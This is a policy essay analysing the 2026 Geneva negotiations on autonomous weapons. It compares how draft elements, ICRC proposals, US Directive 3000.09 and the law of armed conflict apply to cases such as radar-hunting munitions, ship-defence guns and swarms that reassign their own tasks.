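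Norway read the exclusion more narrowly, based on explanations the chair had given the day before. To its delegate, a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road was a specific group because its members were together in space and time, while three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield were not. That is a strange result, since a person has individually chosen each of the three fighters but none of the tanks. But under the narrower reading, the text would still cover some worrying weapons, such as one that hunts three people across a battlefield and will meet them at places and times that nobody knew when it set off.

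Brazil tried to address that problem directly, and its proposal was the closest the talks came to regulating the moment of attack separately from the target. The exclusion would apply only if people had also determined the moment of engagement. Britain later suggested a version that required them to determine the circumstances of engagement instead. Without such a condition, Brazil argued, a state could exclude a weapon merely because someone had picked its target, even if the circumstances of the attack were completely unknown.

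Israel replied that people make the critical judgement when they determine the target, and that the precise moment is a matter of carrying out that judgement. China objected that weapons set off passively have existed since the First World War, and that nobody who uses them can know in advance when they will go off. China's example does not quite fit, because someone who lays a mine hasn't determined a specific target either, so the exclusion would not cover a mine with or without Brazil's addition.

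Israel's argument works for the case of the frigate and the ferry, where the software waits a few minutes for the ferry to move away. It is much weaker if the weapon may follow the frigate for three weeks and strike it in a harbour beside a hospital ship. Whether the attack is proportionate depends on what is near the target, and no one has considered the harbour. Singapore pointed out that a commander can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, not determine them, and proposed wording to that effect. But Brazil feared that this wording would permit the weapons it was worried about, because a commander can claim to have anticipated almost anything.

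When the chair set out his understanding of the paragraph on the last day, he explained the specific group of targets but mentioned no condition about timing. A weapon that waits for a target someone has chosen would therefore probably fall outside the text, however long it waits, though the general law still applies to it.

### Limits on targets, time, area and number

For the weapons it covered, the December draft relied mostly on limits, all of them recommended rather than required. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements the system can carry out by itself. People should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.

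These limits keep a human assessment from going out of date, so they suit weapons that start attacks themselves. A state that followed the draft would have to give up mines that stay armed indefinitely.

The limit on the number of engagements was the most disputed. In August the chair suggested leaving it out, since the text already mentioned the scale of the operation. Türkiye said a fixed number makes little sense when several platforms operate together. Italy thought the limit would not be an effective control and might lead to more systems, presumably because an army allowed only one shot per drone could buy more drones. Portugal, Ireland and the campaigners wanted to keep the limit.

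Unlike the other limits, a cap bounds the harm even when someone has misjudged everything else. In the earlier example of the busy district, about 51 per cent of the drone's matches were civilian vehicles. With a cap of four engagements, a drone that attacked every match would hit about two civilian vehicles before it stopped, compared with about twenty if it had no cap and enough ammunition. Applying the cap to the whole mission instead of to each drone can meet Italy's objection.

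### What counts as changing the mission

One clause in the December draft deals directly with weapons that change their own aims. Under it, states should make sure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own "mission parameters" "without human intervention", for instance by learning in real time. In the last week, Italy supported the clause because it would restrict systems that keep learning after activation and could then alter what people had entered. The United States found it hard to see why such a measure would always be necessary to comply with the rules on attack.

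Almost every word in the clause is open to interpretation. "Significantly", for example, sets no threshold in kilometres or minutes. A United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that the chair was by then using "material" throughout the text, because he thought terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is more familiar to lawyers, but it sets no numerical threshold either.

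A change could count as significant because of its size or because of its effect on the judgement that a person made before launch. Measured by size, the drone sent against the radar at site A makes a small change if it finds the same radar one kilometre away, and a big one if it leaves its box. Measured by the effect on that judgement, even the one-kilometre change is significant if the radar is now next to a clinic. The second measure fits the purpose of the clause better, because it depends on whether the person who approved the attack would have to think again. It is also harder to build into a weapon, because software can measure a distance much more easily than it can recognise that a commander would want to reconsider.

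"Mission parameters" is just as vague. The draft does not define the term, which most naturally refers to the limits it lists elsewhere on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. A weapon can stay within all of these and still abandon its mission. The swarm that left site A because its internal auction gave the drones other work attacked only radars, inside the box and before the deadline. It changed none of the listed parameters, but it left the radar that threatened the aircraft unwatched. Unless the purpose of the mission counts as a parameter, the clause would not apply to that swarm. French officials, who want to ban weapons that modify their "mission framework", face the same problem.

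The phrase "without human intervention" is also disputed. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the GGE that only a human should be able to change the target and the mission parameters. Türkiye wanted a looser rule that would let a person authorise the use of the modified system without approving each modification beforehand. It argued that a weapon cut off by jamming or a cyberattack must still be able to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission.

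On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that the clause, by then paragraph 36(d), did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". No other delegation replied before the chair suspended the meeting. Their silence does not make this the agreed interpretation, but a state would find it awkward to claim later that nobody had raised the point.

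Part of the Turkish reading is plainly right, since a drone ordered to attack a second radar modifies nothing by doing so. But the reading sets no minimum for how specific the authorisation must be. A drone ordered to attack whatever threatens the aircraft could move on from radars to fuel depots without modifying its parameters. Listing "self-protection" beside navigation is also worrying, because flying around a storm harms no one, whereas a patrol boat that protects itself by firing at a coastal radar may start a war. A better version of the rule would let weapons move, wait or give up on their own if pre-authorised, but would require a person to have named the target types for any attack.

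### Control with or without the word "human"

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed. In August the chair suggested changing the order to "control and human judgment", because some delegations found "human" confusing directly before "control".

The American delegation welcomed this. It said that the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control", and that neither control nor judgement was a legal standard under customary law. It added that weapons had for decades contained automated measures of control that put human judgements into effect. The delegation accepted that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but said that the law did not require anyone to make a specific determination of legal compliance before each use, and that doing so was not always practical.

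The Americans have a point that a machine can control a weapon. A timer that switches off a mine does so without a person present. But their objection to a specific determination is puzzling. If a commander has to judge in good faith whether an attack is proportionate, then a commander who goes ahead has surely determined that the attack would be lawful. Perhaps the Americans fear that courts or other governments would ask for a written finding for every strike.

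Portugal wanted to restore the original word order because control needs to be human as well. Ireland accepted the new order but proposed wording to prevent its misuse. Under that wording, people would have to keep both the judgement needed to determine that the effects will be lawful and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The Irish delegate said that a single decision before activation should not replace human judgement indefinitely, since it means less over time.

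Ireland's proposal covers weapons left on watch. The crew of a ship-defence gun could meet it by keeping someone at the console who can switch the gun off. A mine with no off switch would fail, and so would a loitering munition with no radio link, even if it flew for only ten minutes over a sea that an aircraft had just searched. Ireland described the standard as one that states already meet, which seems optimistic. Switzerland's version was easier to satisfy because it required control to give human judgement a practical effect on the system's operation, and limits set in advance could do that. The Swiss version is more reasonable for short missions in empty places, but the Irish one is safer for a weapon that waits for months.

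The adopted report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Before adoption, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

### What the Red Cross would add

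The ICRC thought the July 2026 draft was good enough for starting negotiations but not for a treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add two provisions and to keep the ban on using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack.

One rule proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. It would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. They might also violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so that no one survives. The ICRC is also concerned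 about their use outside war. Armed groups and terrorists might acquire them, and so might police forces, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank will not become a civilian object between a weapon's activation and its impact, but some other targets could. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon activated during the military trip might strike during the civilian one.

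Together, these provisions would remove most of the difficult cases of target selection. They would ban the South Korean sentry gun in any mode that lets it fire on people without an order, and any drone that targets soldiers by their shape. Harpy would remain legal. One weakness is that the rules depend on what the target profile represents, not on who is killed. A weapon whose profile represents army lorries may still kill everyone inside, including the wounded. The ICRC's general restrictions on time, place and scale would have to address that risk.

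According to a United Nations transcript of 2 September, the United States objected even to the existing ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Its delegate called the wording unclear and said it would create a new prohibition on conduct that is already prohibited. If the conduct is already illegal, repeating the ban puts little burden on a law-abiding state, and it could still help engineers know what to test for.

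### The Russian case for leaving the law alone

Russia accepts that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that human control is important, but would let each state decide what form that control takes. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions, and that these weapons could considerably reduce the harm war does.

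This position is coherent, and the general law does prohibit a lot. A commander who sends a drone into a busy district knowing that half its matches are civilian already breaks it. But states that agree on the principles disagree on how to apply them to a weapon that acts hours after activation. They have not settled whether the attack begins at launch or at the match, or how specific a target must be. Ireland replied to similar arguments by saying that the convention exists because general principles need elaborating when new weapons appear. It is also hard to see how outsiders could check a form of control that each state defines for itself.

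Russia had a better argument about the draft's wording. The draft said weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the Russian delegate complained that no one had established what these terms meant in practice. "Predictable" is ambiguous, since a weapon such as Harpy can follow a predictable rule and still hit a target its crew could not predict.

Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four terms, in steps:

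1. The text asks people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it will be lawful.
2. They can do that only if they can anticipate its behaviour, so it must be predictable.
3. Their judgement means something only if the weapon then behaves that way consistently, so it must be reliable.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators have to find out what happened and who was responsible, so the weapon must be traceable and explainable.

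The argument's first three steps are convincing. The fourth is a little too strong, since a record of what the sensors registered and which software version was running may be enough to establish responsibility, even if no engineer can explain every internal calculation. Russia had offered to work on definitions, which would have been the obvious solution.

Instead, the terms disappeared from the final version. Human Rights Watch reports that it contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to ethical considerations or design and development. It blames changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post account that diplomats revised the text behind closed doors for nearly 15 hours on the last day, and that the Russian and US delegations also removed a requirement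 that people review targets identified by AI before an attack.

Omitting design and development matters most for weapons that might change their mission. After launch, an officer can do little about a badly written objective or software that learns from market stalls, but designers and developers could have prevented these problems years earlier.

### American reviews and exemptions

The United States prefers national rules and has more detailed ones than most countries. Under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement and that testing covers realistic conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

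Several kinds of weapon need no such review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack and fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels already on operations, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

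The exemption for defending crewed bases and ships is sensible because it covers weapons like Phalanx, which armed forces have used for decades in narrow circumstances. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify. An uncrewed patrol boat that fires back at a coastal radar might well qualify if an operator is watching, because it is defending itself against equipment. But no sailor's life is at stake on board, and this is the kind of weapon most likely to turn a navigation error into a battle.

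These rules may change soon, because the White House has ordered an update. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, IANS reports. A directive is easier to change than a treaty because one government can rewrite it on its own.

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic also tried to set limits, refusing to let the Department of War use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Such a limit applies only to the models of the company that demands it, and the department can buy from a competitor. It also would not cover software that only suggests targets. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

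### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so the majority could not start negotiations there.

The parties met for their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Seven countries, led by Brazil, Austria and others, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International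 adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

Under a compromise reached early on Saturday morning, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews, and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused states of putting the problem off.

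The new mandate is to develop an instrument, whereas the old one was only to formulate elements for one, which is some reason for optimism. But the states that removed provisions in September can block or weaken them again in 2028. Even a binding protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries most likely to build these weapons. Austria warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Most of those disagreements are about what states are willing to accept, so two years of better drafting may not help much.

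### Five cases under the rules

The table applies four sets of rules to five cases discussed earlier. The Geneva column uses the December draft and the chair's reading of the definition on the last day. The ICRC column uses the ICRC's treaty proposals, which include a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

| Case | Law of armed conflict | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva elements | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
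| Radar-hunting munition that searches for two hours | Lawful if the user can foresee what stands near the radars | Senior review | Covered; needs limits on target type, time and area | Allowed within limits |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode, with a crew watching | Usually lawful in wartime on the open sea | Exempt from senior review | Covered; needs limits and a way to switch it off | Allowed within limits |
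| Drone that loses its link and strikes a similar lorry | Doubtful, unless the user assessed such strikes beforehand | Autonomous, so senior review | Covered, because nobody determined the second lorry | Allowed only if it can strike nothing but military lorries |
| Swarm that gives itself a new task | Probably unlawful, because nobody can foresee the effects | Senior review; must stop or ask if it cannot keep to the operator's intentions | Covered; a significant change needs a person | Banned as unpredictable |
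| Officer who approves each target in 20 seconds | Probably unlawful where a better check was feasible | Usually semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Probably outside | The bans do not apply |

The rules treat the radar-hunting munition and the ship-defence gun similarly, with reasonable results in both cases. People know what kind of object these weapons attack, and the limits work best when the area is small and the time short. The main disagreement is over the gun in peacetime. None of the four sets of rules addresses whether it would be wise to risk a fight by shooting down a foreign drone on the morning of peace talks, because the law of armed conflict regulates only how states fight.

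Whether the Geneva text covers the drone that loses its link depends on what the drone is designed to do when it loses sight of the marked lorry. If it aborts, it stays with the target that a person determined and falls outside the text. If it can look for another lorry, the capability test covers it from the start, although the exclusion for a chosen target might still apply until it switches. The 2012 edition of the American directive expressly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets after losing contact. This rule would be worth copying because it is clear and an engineer can test for it.

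The entries for the swarm apply when it changes its target types or leaves its area, like the one that crossed into a neutral country to destroy a fuel depot. Nearly all the rules would cover that, at least on paper. A swarm that only abandons its assigned task stays within its listed parameters, so the Geneva clause probably would not apply. Since it attacks only enemy radars, it may not break the law of armed conflict either. American policy comes closest to covering this case because it requires engagements to be consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator.

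Most of the special rules do not cover nominal approval. Both the American and the Geneva definitions depend on whether a person intervenes, and an officer who taps a screen 1,440 times in a shift does intervene each time. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover these cases either, because it applies only to autonomous weapons. The general duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies, but an investigator could apply it only with records of what the officer saw and how long each approval took. A requirement for people to review targets identified by AI could naturally have included a standard for that review, such as access to the underlying intelligence and time to read it. According to the Washington Post, the American and Russian delegations removed that requirement, among other provisions, on the last day.
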